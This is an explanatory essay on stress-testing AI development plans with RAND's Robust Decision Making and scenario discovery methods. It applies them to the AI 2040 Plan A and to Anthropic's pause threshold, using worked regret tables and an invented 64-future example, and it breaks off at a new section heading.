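# Stress-testing AI development plans: finding the conditions under which a plan fails

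## Why plans for AI development are tested against many futures

A plan for AI development is a set of rules for what a developer or government will do as AI systems grow more capable, including how it will respond to certain observations. Examples are "keep to the release schedule", "stop when a model passes a danger threshold on a test", and "pause if the other leading developers agree to pause". Stress-testing a plan means running it through many simulated futures to see where it fails. The next step, scenario discovery, is a statistical search of the results for a few simple conditions that separate the futures in which the plan fails from those in which it works.

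The large AI companies already publish plans with conditions in them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical gates and DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, under which results on internal evaluations trigger stricter safety requirements. The conditions can also involve other companies. In February 2026, Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether Anthropic ever pauses under that plan therefore depends partly on how far behind its competitors are, which it does not control and cannot know exactly.

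Each of these rules relies on a guess. Keeping to a schedule is safe only if the safeguards (the measures a developer needs before it can tolerate a dangerous ability) are ready before the ability arrives. A stopping threshold works only if capability rises in steps small enough for some tested model to land near the threshold, because a large jump between tested models can go past it. An agreed pause depends on how close the nearest developer outside the agreement is. One way to deal with these guesses is to build the plan on the best forecast.

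### What the forecasts offer a planner

Forecasters mostly ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests. The median forecast for AGI's arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and both use a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

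Other people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) much sooner. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the field for RAND, an American policy research institute, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). They note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the frontier laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years, while prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power centre on the 2030s. Serious estimates therefore span about twenty years.

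Forecasts of AI progress also change over time. The latest large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey. According to FutureSearch, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who maintain a detailed model of AI timelines, moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. They moved them slightly earlier again in a later 2026 update. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

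Some of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. Kokotajlo and Lifland's model predicts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would fire its human software engineers before it stopped using the AI for coding. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a different event. In the survey of researchers, the median for full automation of labour was 2116, some 69 years after the median for machines that beat humans at every task. But Sarma and colleagues find that substantial disagreement remains among people who share a definition and look at the same data. People in the same organisation with similar training often reach very different conclusions.

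A planner who assumes advanced AI will arrive in 2047 may have no safeguards ready if it arrives within one to four years. Planning for the short estimate may lead to a pause that achieves very little if AI takes longer. Even a correct date would leave out much of what the rules depend on, such as how much each model improves on the last and whether a given course of action would change the date.

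### Deep uncertainty

The technical name for this situation is deep uncertainty. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) uses the term for cases in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree, which model best links their actions to the results, or how probable different future events are. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) gives an earlier, wider definition that includes disagreement about how desirable the outcomes are. That disagreement becomes acute when the parties have to decide what counts as failure.

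Uncertainty about dangerous AI abilities is deeper than most uncertainty because nobody has widely accepted probabilities for them. A life insurer, by contrast, does not know when a given customer will die, but it has mortality tables that hardly anyone disputes.

More data from the past may not be enough to identify a single reliable forecast. In a 2000 study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, Robalino and Lempert built a simulation with thirty uncertain inputs. They searched for the most varied set of versions that reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, and ended with 1,611. These versions' projections of mid-century greenhouse gas emissions differed by up to a factor of ten. The record of AI capability is far shorter than the record of the world economy, so it seems likely that an even wider range of models would fit it.

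### Starting from the plan

Analysts call the usual way of using forecasts in policy "predict, then act". They use the evidence to make a best estimate of the future, then recommend the plan that does best given that estimate. In the full version, they assign a probability p(f) to every possible future f and recommend the plan with the largest sum of p(f) × u(plan, f) over all futures, where u(plan, f) measures how well the plan turns out in future f. This is a good method if people know the probabilities and accept them.

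Under deep uncertainty, nobody can assign each future a probability p(f) that the other parties accept. Lempert and colleagues describe two bad results of basing the choice of plan on projections anyway. One is gridlock, in which the participants argue about projections and never choose a plan. The other is overconfidence, in which they settle on a projection and pick the plan that suits it, and the plan fails when the future turns out differently. Mengesha expects both results from AI policies made the same way.

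Robust Decision Making (RDM), the method RAND developed in response, starts with a plan, often the current one, and does not require agreement on a single forecast. Analysts use a computer model to calculate u(plan, f) for hundreds or thousands of futures, where each future f is one complete set of values for everything the planner does not control. They then look for what the futures in which the plan fails have in common. Only after that do the parties need to consider probability, and they need not agree on p(f) for every future. They need only judge whether the failing futures, taken together, are likely enough to justify a different plan. Lempert and colleagues describe this as asking what one would have to believe to reject option A and choose option B.

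RAND's best example comes from insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, a federal guarantee that compensates insurers for losses from very large attacks. When renewal came up in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the act would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that after a large attack Congress would give nothing to property owners without insurance. RAND's analysts could not predict what a future Congress would do either, so they let compensation range from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses and ran their model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. Two of the 17 mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The act saved taxpayers money across a very wide range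 of values for both. The agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation. This is RAND's account of its own work, and Congress may have had other reasons for renewing the act, as it did, but the arithmetic shows how one unexamined assumption in a forecast can settle a policy question.

### From combat simulations to scenario discovery

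The method grew out of a dispute over computer models of war. In the early 1980s RAND worked hard on combat simulations meant to predict future conflicts and so guide decisions about weapons and strategy. In April 1982 Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands, and a British task force sailed for the South Atlantic. Everyone knew which forces would meet, and the voyage left time for analysis, so RAND's sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

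Steven Bankes, a RAND researcher, answered this in 1993 by separating two uses of a model. A consolidative model combines the known facts and, once validated, can stand in for the real world. An exploratory model shows what follows from many different assumptions without favouring any of them, and people use one when they cannot validate any single model. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026), a paper on policy simulations whose characters are language models, relies on the same distinction. It holds that the accuracy of any single run matters less than what a set of plausible runs reveals about when a strategy succeeds or fails. On this view, the sceptics of 1982 should have asked whether the simulations would help the British decide what forces to send and how to use them.

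RDM's other main source is Assumption-Based Planning, a method RAND devised to help the US Army adjust its plans at the end of the Cold War. Planners start with an organisation's written plan and look for its "load-bearing" assumptions, meaning those that would make the plan fail if they proved wrong. They then ask which of these could prove wrong during the plan's lifetime.

Lempert and Popper trace RDM to the early 1990s at RAND, when they were struggling separately with climate change and with eastern Europe's transition from communism to market economies. In the 2003 book, Lempert and colleagues set out the approach at length and tried it on global sustainable development over the twenty-first century. They recommended considering large ensembles of futures (hundreds to millions), choosing strategies that do reasonably well across them over the strategy that is best for one, adapting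 strategies as information comes in, and having people and computers explore the results together. People would look at computer-drawn "landscapes" of futures and form a hunch about which strategy was robust, and the computer would then search the ensemble for counterexamples.

Scenario discovery made the search for failures more systematic. Groves and Lempert introduced a statistical method for finding policy-relevant scenarios in 2007, and Bryant and Lempert developed it in *Thinking Inside the Box* in 2010. The method starts with a database of simulated futures, each marked as a success or a failure for the plan. An algorithm, most often PRIM, then searches for a short description of the futures in which the plan fails. The description has to be accurate and simple enough for a decision maker to read and debate.

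### Forecasts, stories and one-at-a-time tests

Scenario discovery finds combinations of conditions under which a plan mostly fails in a given model. Readers can easily mistake this result for a forecast, which attaches a date or probability to an event. Whether the conditions will hold is a separate question, which forecasts can help answer.

The word "scenario" also causes confusion, because most organisations that use scenarios write stories. *How to think about an uncertain future*, a forum post that compares planning tools, describes the usual procedure as identifying the critical uncertainties, writing internally consistent descriptions of the future around them, and then developing plans that hold up in all of them. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which follows a first set from 2023, belongs to this tradition. Such stories help people take an uncomfortable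 future seriously, which a table of simulation results rarely does. But a handful of stories has to represent a huge number of possible futures, and the choice can look arbitrary or biased. The writers also choose the stories before anyone tests a plan against them, whereas scenario discovery finds its scenarios by testing a plan. Those scenarios describe the conditions under which that plan fails, so a different plan will generally have different scenarios.

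Testing a plan by varying one input at a time can miss failures that occur only when several things go wrong together. A technically minded planner would probably try this method first. The planner sets every uncertain factor to its expected value, moves one up and down while holding the rest fixed, notes the effect, and goes on to the next.

This happened to a water agency in Southern California. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency had a long-range plan from 2005, and RAND tested it in 200 simulated cases that varied six uncertain factors. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, came out at least 20 percent above the best estimate. By that measure the plan failed in about 120 of the 200. (That is not a 60 percent chance of failure. The count depends on which cases the analysts chose to run.) Of the six factors, only a specific combination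 of three led to high costs:

- a drop in precipitation of 10 percent or more
- a drop of 3 percent or more in the precipitation that percolates into the region's aquifers
- larger effects of climate change on imported water than the agency expected

Lempert and colleagues stress that these factors affect the plan only in combination. Someone who started from the expected case and changed one factor at a time would have seen the plan survive each change and called it safe. Three conditions that either hold or do not hold make eight combinations. Changing one condition at a time tests four of them, the expected case and three single departures from it, and misses the one that breaks the plan. With ten such conditions, it tests 11 of 1,024 combinations.

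An AI development plan could easily withstand either of two problems alone but fail when they occur together. A large jump in capability may do no harm if safeguards are ready early, and late safeguards may do no harm if capability grows slowly. A planner who checks each problem separately could miss this failure.

### How far the method has reached AI

Several authors have asked for something like this in AI policy, Mengesha most directly. Mengesha argues that the companies' safety policies are good at controlling deployment inside one organisation but weak at adapting to what happens outside it, and offers robust decision making (RDM) as the alternative framework. However, the paper's concrete proposal is different from RDM. It is a registry where laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file in advance what they intend to do in specified crises.

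Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios and to stop optimising around point estimates. They also recommend independent stress tests of influential forecasting models, rather than of plans. Language models did the primary drafting of their report, and RAND researchers directed, checked and revised the work. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) makes the general case for these methods in a period of rapid transformation. It covers seventy-five years of growth in human activity and its effects on the planet, so it supports using the methods for AI only by extension.

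The most specific proposal, in the 2026 forum post *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, is for someone to build an open model of the AI policy landscape, generate tens of thousands of futures with it, and help think tanks test their proposals against them. The post's author had seen many AI scenarios and probabilistic forecasts, but no computational exploratory modelling.

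That claim is not correct for AI policy in general. Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, had already used RDM on thousands of potential futures to study how automation policy affects economic growth and the distribution of wealth. RAND has also run exercises in which people play officials in an AGI crisis, such as the one reported in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), though a group of players can get through only a few futures. The author seems to be right about the narrower question of when a developer should continue, stop or pause, on which no published scenario-discovery study had come to light by October 2026.

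One likely reason is the lack of a model to run. For the water agency, RAND could build on WEAP, an existing platform for water planning. The nearest equivalents for AI are the timeline and takeoff models. These forecast capability but don't represent how a developer would respond under its plan, and Sarma and colleagues think they need much more independent checking. Anyone testing an AI plan therefore has to write the model too, and the other parties may dispute its structure as much as its numbers.

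## Writing down the plan, the uncertain factors and what counts as failure

RAND analysts sort what goes into a model for testing a plan under four letters, XLRM, a scheme that Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in their 2003 book. X covers the uncertain factors that affect the outcome but are outside the planner's control. L covers the policy levers, which the planner does control. R covers the relations, the equations or rules that turn factors and levers into an outcome. M covers the measures people use to judge that outcome.

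| Letter | Contents | Examples for AI development |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertain factors | How much each model improves on the last; when a dangerous ability arrives; how far behind the nearest rival is; how long a treaty lasts |
| L | Policy levers | Release schedule; test scores that trigger a pause; spending on safeguards; treaty terms |
| R | Relations | How computing power turns into capability; how a rival reacts to a pause |
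| M | Measures | Harm from dangerous models; months of delay; benefits that people go without |

Whether a quantity is a lever or an uncertain factor depends on who is planning. The world's supply of AI chips is an uncertain factor for a single company, which has to take it as given, but it could be a lever for the American and Chinese governments acting together.

### Turning Plan A into rules

Most advice on AI policy is too general to simulate. An exception is the Plan A scenario in *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the earlier scenario AI 2027. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the new scenario on 9 July 2026. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors, including the timeline forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland. They offer Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments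 act together to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040.

The plan depends on controlling AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor who does not speak for the project, explains how. The few companies that design these chips and the few factories that make them are all in the United States, China or countries strongly influenced by one of the two. The two governments would let factories sell only to licensed customers, trace the chips already sold, and move them into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips.

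As instructions for a computer program, the plan comes to something like this:

1. When the United States and China sign the deal, both declare their computing infrastructure and all new training runs stop.
2. When auditors can monitor the data centres, training resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. Companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but do not release the model weights (the files needed to run a model).
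3. When models reach the level of the best human minds, the ceiling stops rising. Those models work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.
4. When people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments hand them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons.
5. If the deal collapses, each side destroys its own new data centres before the other can seize them. To make this credible, each builds them in a country where the rival could easily intervene.

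The rules still need to specify how fast the ceiling rises, which test shows that a model matches the best human minds, and what evidence of alignment is enough. The length of the pause is also unclear. Astral Codex Ten sets aside about ten years for alignment work after a pause in the mid-2030s, but puts the handover around 2040.

The rules should not include the scenario's dates, because those dates describe only one future. A rule to pause "in the mid-2030s" would achieve nothing if AI had stalled in 2031, and would come too late if superintelligence arrived in 2032. Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the scenario, recommended removing all the dates. Zvi replies that nobody can tell such a story properly without them. That seems right for a story, but in a simulation each run produces its own dates.

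The political starting point is harder to deal with. The scenario lets America make only good decisions, while other countries behave as its authors expect. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy depends on. He reports that individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. This is a good objection to treating the scenario as a test of the plan, but an analyst can still test the plan by starting every run from a signed deal and stating that the results apply only if governments sign. The analyst can't also assume that the deal survives, because by Friedman's account the scenario authors' own analysis gives it a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

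### Turning a company's threshold into rules

Anthropic's policy also needs to be written as a program. Its rule of pausing only with a significant lead might work as follows. The company tests each new model. If a model's score reaches a trigger T and the safeguards for that level are not ready, the company estimates its lead over the nearest rival. If the lead is at least K months, it pauses until the safeguards are ready. Otherwise it continues.

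The word "significant" doesn't give K a specific value. Suppose the nearest rival could be anywhere from 3 to 12 months behind. If K is 3 months, Anthropic pauses every time it lacks safeguards, and if K is 13 months, it never pauses. Two people could therefore support the same sentence with opposite policies in mind. An analyst who can't find out which policy the company means should test the plan under both.

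The program also has to keep the true values separate from what the developer can observe. A test can miss a dangerous ability that a model has, and the developer can act only on the test score. Similarly, the developer has to estimate the rival's position from whatever the rival has released. If the rules in the simulation respond to the true values, any threshold plan will look better than it is.

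### Listing the uncertain factors

The plan's own text is a good place to start the list, because authors often state the conditions their plan needs. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the project's advice on when to prefer Plan S, a full shutdown of frontier development, to Plan A. The advice is to prefer Plan S insofar as the reader thinks the deal is stable and that building more capable AIs early in the deal does little for safety or adds more risk than it removes. That gives two uncertain factors, which are how long the deal would last and how much sound safety work stronger AIs would contribute.

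Under Plan A, the world builds many more data centres during the slowdown. Co-author Thomas Larsen examines this choice in a supplement on the plan's assumptions. According to the summary, he concludes that it makes sense only if covert projects are a serious concern and both verification and the threat to destroy the data centres are reliable. Assumption-Based Planning calls these load-bearing assumptions and asks planners to name them, as Larsen does.

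Some of the factors already have ranges. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the project, includes a passage from the authors' study of covert projects. They estimate that China, with a year to prepare, could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI-relevant computing power at the start of the deal. This is an 80 percent interval, so they see a one-in-five chance that the true share lies outside it. The estimate also assumes competent American enforcement. A stress test should therefore include shares above 1.4 percent, perhaps well above, because a plan that relies on finding hidden chips is most likely to fail if more of them stay hidden.

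Unstated assumptions are harder to find, and outsiders are often better at finding them than authors. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project announcement points out that political leaders in the scenario adopt the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The reader also notes that the scenario leaves out the possibility of a government taking over the AI companies, although the legal means exist. The writer of the summary would have liked more on what happens if capabilities progress more slowly than in the scenario.

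Disagreement among experts is a second source. Zvi lists the main objections to Plan A, and sorting them under the four letters shows what kind of dispute each one is. "China would never do it" and the complaint that alignment is too hard for the plan to work both concern uncertain factors. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds a version of the second view, and expects people working with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. People who think the market can handle alignment disagree with him about the same factor, so one range can cover both views. But the objection that controls on computing power amount to authoritarianism is about measures. Simulations can't settle it, so the analyst should report the loss of freedom as a separate outcome or admit to leaving it out.

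Past surprises help in deciding how wide to make the ranges. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear arms treaties START and New START held for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A range of 2 to 30 years for an AI deal therefore has some precedent, though two cases are weak evidence. AI progress can also be slower than predicted. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) quotes the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

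The think tank CFG offers one way to organise a list of uncertain factors. It built five AI scenarios by consulting experts, systematically identifying factors and using morphological analysis, in which analysts give each factor a few possible values and examine the combinations. An analyst preparing a simulation can list factors and values in the same way, but doesn't need to choose five scenarios because a computer can run all the combinations.

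Ranges can be too wide as well as too narrow. The economists Dominitz and Manski make an argument about missing data that also applies to AI development plans. Decision theory takes the set of possible futures as given, but the best choice can change markedly with that set. They use "incredible certitude" to mean a strong belief with no credible foundation, such as a single arrival date. The opposite extreme is the "nihilist", who disregards credible information and treats almost anything as possible. A planner who lets AI capability jump by any amount on any day will learn nothing from the test, because every plan will fail somewhere.

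### Small models and detailed ones

The number of factors limits how detailed the model can be. Ten factors with four values each make 4^10, or 1,048,576, futures. Running them all takes 12 days if each run takes one second, but about 120 years if each run takes an hour. Analysts can run a sample instead, but rare combinations may then appear only once or twice, or not at all.

Plan A, by contrast, describes one future in great detail, with more than a dozen supplements. *Additional research for Plan A* gives a good reason for this detail, which is that a plan nobody has worked through concretely even once is likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions. But the detailed story shows only that the plan can hold together in one future that suits it. It seems sensible to use the story to find the rules and factors, and a small model to vary them.

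*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model with few parts. Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of alignment research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g that is slower than racing. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it. If the risk is high, holding back is an equilibrium and racing is not. If the risk is intermediate, both are equilibria, so the same two firms might do either.

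These results depend on the structure of the model. Capability rises smoothly, so a firm can stop exactly at the safety threshold, which it could not do if capability came in large jumps. The threshold also rises at a fixed rate g, whatever the firms do. But under Plan A, more capable AIs are supposed to speed up safety research. If they do, a pause also slows the safeguards, and a fixed g will make pausing look better than it is.

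Some disputes about AI are entirely about structure. In the comments on the AI Futures Project scenario, one critic argues that researchers will probably discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, in which case controls on giant data centres would not prevent disaster. Another commenter replies that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. In a discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commenter adds that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than frontier models use seem historically rare. According to a further comment, Plan A holds algorithms back while hardware accumulates, so a breakthrough would matter more than it would if governments limited the hardware.

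An analyst can't settle this by changing the inputs to a model that leaves out breakthroughs. For example, an older model of AI takeoff from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy multiplies physical computing power by software efficiency to get "effective compute". It assumes that AGI comes from improving and scaling up current methods, so running it with different inputs would never include a new paradigm.

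The usual remedy is to treat the structure as another uncertain factor. The analyst writes two versions of the disputed relation, adds to X a switch that selects between them, and runs the plan under both. If the plan fails under the same conditions either way, the parties can stop arguing about the structure. If the conditions differ, they know that the disagreement matters to the plan. This works only for structures that somebody has thought of.

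How quickly a cheat could pull ahead under Plan A may be one such switch. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's calculation that a covert programme with 1.5 percent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a different cheat, who breaks out later using hardware accumulated under the plan and algorithms that are public but banned. That cheat could have superintelligence within a week. A simulation of Plan A that includes only the covert programme would miss this quicker failure.

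### A fixed limit or regret

The simplest definition of failure is a fixed limit, such as the Southern California water agency's limit on costs. The alternative is regret, the gap between a plan's result and the result of the best available plan in the same future. In the notation of u(plan, f):

regret(plan, f) = [highest u(any available plan, f)] − u(plan, f)

The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a developer can either keep going or wait a year, and waiting loses 30 points in delayed benefits in each of three possible futures (all numbers here are invented). In "late ability", the safeguards are ready before the dangerous ability arrives, and nobody is harmed. In "early ability", keeping going does 80 points of harm, and waiting cuts this to 10. In "reckless rival", a competitor releases a dangerous model whatever the developer does. That release does 90 points of harm,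 or 70 if the developer waited and used the year to help others prepare.

| Future | Total cost of keeping going | Total cost of waiting | Regret of keeping going | Regret of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late ability | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Early ability | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Reckless rival | 90 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

With a fixed limit of 50 points, keeping going fails in the early-ability and reckless-rival futures, and waiting fails only in the reckless-rival future. If a plan instead counts as failing when its regret is more than 20, keeping going fails only in the early-ability future, and waiting fails only in the late-ability future.

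Much of the difference comes from the reckless-rival future, where both plans go badly and switching between them would hardly help. A fixed limit marks that future as a failure, which is right if the parties want to know when they are in danger but less useful for choosing between the plans. Regret helps with that choice but can hide the danger, since keeping going has zero regret in a future with 90 points of harm. For AI it is probably best to record both measures. A fixed limit is essential where an outcome, such as mass deaths, is unacceptable whatever the alternatives.

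Regret can also help choose a plan when nobody agrees on probabilities. Dominitz and Manski set out three criteria. Maximising expected welfare, the Bayesian approach, needs a probability for every future. Maximin, which Abraham Wald studied, picks the plan with the best worst case. Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage suggested in 1951 because he found maximin too pessimistic, picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

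In the table above, maximin favours the plan to keep going, because its worst cost is 90, compared with 100 for waiting. Minimax regret favours waiting, because its largest regret is 30, compared with 40 for keeping going. If all three futures are equally likely, the two plans tie at an average cost of about 57, so the Bayesian choice depends on small differences in probabilities that the parties don't agree on. Dominitz and Manski like that minimax regret limits how far a choice can fall short of the best one, but they don't claim that decision theory favours any of the three criteria.

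The result also depends on which futures the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out the early-ability future, continuing is better than waiting in both remaining futures. Waiting is then dominated, so the analyst would not choose it under any criterion. Dominitz and Manski expect this error when the set of futures is too small.

Another weakness of minimax regret is that the choice can depend on plans nobody would adopt. Suppose there is a third option, a crash programme of defences against the rival's model, in which the developer also keeps going. It costs 50 points and prevents all harm from the rival, but not from the developer's own models, so its total costs are 50, 130 and 50. The best result in the reckless-rival future is now 50, and the regret of waiting there rises from 10 to 50. The largest regret of keeping going is still 40, so the choice changes from waiting to keeping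 going, even though the crash programme itself has a largest regret of 90 and would not be chosen. Anyone reporting regret should therefore say which plans they compared, and should be suspicious of a list that one party drew up.

### Counting the cost of delay

If the only measure is harm from the developer's own models, the best plan is to stop training models forever, because that plan passes in every future. This result doesn't show whether stopping is a good idea. Some people think it is, and the simulation should let them argue for it with the downsides included.

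Astral Codex Ten gives four reasons to worry about developing AI too slowly. Treaties tend to break down over time. A covert project has longer to succeed. Chips and algorithms improve until anyone can train a dangerous model on modest hardware. Finally, the world stays exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help reduce. This continued exposure is a direct harm of delay, as is the later arrival of medical and economic benefits. The other three reasons are ways in which delay raises the risk from AI itself, so they belong in the relations. An analyst who also lists them as direct harms will count them twice.

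Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how to include a cost of delay in the calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the profits of two equally matched firms grow by 5 percent a year when both race, that the firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year, and that safety advances at half the racing speed. If both firms keep pace with the safety threshold, their profits grow by 2.5 percent a year. A stream of profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate k has a present value of 1/(0.10 − k), so keeping pace with safety is worth 1/0.075, or about 13.3. Racing is worth 1/0.05, or 20, if disaster never happens, in which case restraint costs the firms a third of the value of racing.

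A constant chance h of disaster per year lowers the value of racing to 1/(0.05 + h). Racing and restraint are then equally good at h = 0.025, or 2.5 percent a year. In general, the break-even risk is (1 − g) times the growth rate of profits under racing. Waiting costs less the faster safety advances. But the model measures only profit, and firms lose only their future earnings in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms gave some weight to everyone else's losses. A government using the same equations would need to add those losses, and would then accept a much longer delay.

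### An invented example with 64 futures

A small example can show all four letters at work. It is invented, and its numbers describe no real company or model. A developer releases a new model every 6 months. Capability starts at 0, and each model is J points stronger than the one before, so model number n arrives at month 6n with a level of n × J. A dangerous ability appears in the first model whose level is at least D. The nearest rival is L months behind. (This L has nothing to do with the levers in XLRM.)

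The uncertain factors are J, D and L:

- J, the capability jump, is 5, 10, 20 or 40 points
- D, the level at which the dangerous ability appears, is 30, 60, 90 or 120 points
- L, the rival lag, is 3, 6, 9 or 12 months

Four values for each of the three factors give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 futures. These values only need to be easy to compute with, not to match the evidence on realistic jumps and arrival times.

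Under the schedule plan, the one being tested, the developer never stops, whatever the tests show, and has its safeguards ready at month 24. The plan fails if the dangerous ability arrives before then. The third model comes out at month 18. The fourth comes out at month 24, just as the safeguards are ready, so it counts as safe. The plan therefore fails exactly when the third model already has the ability, which happens when 3J is at least D. If J is 20 and D is 60, the third model reaches 60, and the ability arrives six months before the safeguards. If J is still 20 but D is 90, the ability first appears in the fifth model at month 30, and the plan succeeds.

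The table gives the month in which the ability arrives for each combination of J and D.

| Capability jump | D = 30 | D = 60 | D = 90 | D = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J = 5 | 36 | 72 | 108 | 144 |
| J = 10 | 18 (fails) | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| J = 20 | 12 (fails) | 18 (fails) | 30 | 36 |
| J = 40 | 6 (fails) | 12 (fails) | 18 (fails) | 18 (fails) |

The schedule plan fails in seven of the 16 combinations. Each combination is paired with all four rival lags, so the plan fails in 28 of the 64 futures. The rival lag doesn't affect this plan because the developer never stops, so the rival has no chance to catch up. The lag will matter once the developer adopts a plan that includes stopping.

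A developer that stopped for good at month 0 would avoid this kind of failure in all 64 futures. The example therefore has a second measure, which is how many months a plan delays models relative to the schedule. The schedule plan's delay is zero in every future.

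## Setting the range for capability jumps

In the invented example, the schedule plan fails when three capability jumps are enough to reach the dangerous ability. An analyst who tests a real plan has to choose the sizes of those jumps from evidence. The evidence is confusing because people use the word "jump" for three different things:

- a break in the trend, meaning a lasting change in the speed or level of AI progress, such as a new training method might cause
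- a leap in a test score, meaning a sudden rise on one benchmark (a standard set of test problems), for example from 5 to 80 percent
- a gap between tested models, meaning the difference in capability between one model the developer tests and the next

There is a gap between measurements even when growth is smooth. A child measured on each birthday may be several centimetres taller each time without ever having grown suddenly. The J in the invented example is a gap of this kind. Breaks in the trend matter to a stress test because they make some gaps larger, and leaps in a score matter when the plan's trigger is a score on that test.

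### How a growth rate becomes a gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

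If growth is smooth, the gap is the growth per year multiplied by the years between tests. At 15 points a year, a developer that tests a new model every six months gets gaps of 7.5 points. If it tests every two months, the gaps shrink to 2.5 points, even though the technology is improving at the same rate.

A plan with a trigger depends heavily on the size of the gap between successive models. Suppose the plan is to stop at a score of 160, and a dangerous ability appears at 165 (both numbers are invented). With gaps of 7.5 points, the developer might test one model at 159 and the next at 166.5. The trigger works as written, but the model that sets it off already has the ability. With gaps of 2.5 points, the model after 159 scores 161.5, and the developer stops before the ability appears.

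Smooth growth guarantees a warning only if the margin between the trigger and the ability is at least as large as the gap between successive models. If the margin is smaller, and models are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, the chance that one lands inside the margin is the margin divided by the gap. Here that is 5/7.5, or two in three, so the trigger comes too late one time in three even though nothing unexpected happens. Any delay in noticing the ability would make late triggers more common.

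Published scores show that the gaps between successive models are uneven. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026, all of them reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The 12 gaps between them range from 0.3 to 6.0 points, with a median of 2.2. But those models come from three companies, and a plan usually governs only one company's models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 ten weeks later, a gain of 5 points when the trend would have given less than 3. Each score is uncertain by about two points either way, so some of the unevenness is probably measurement error.

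### The case for smooth progress

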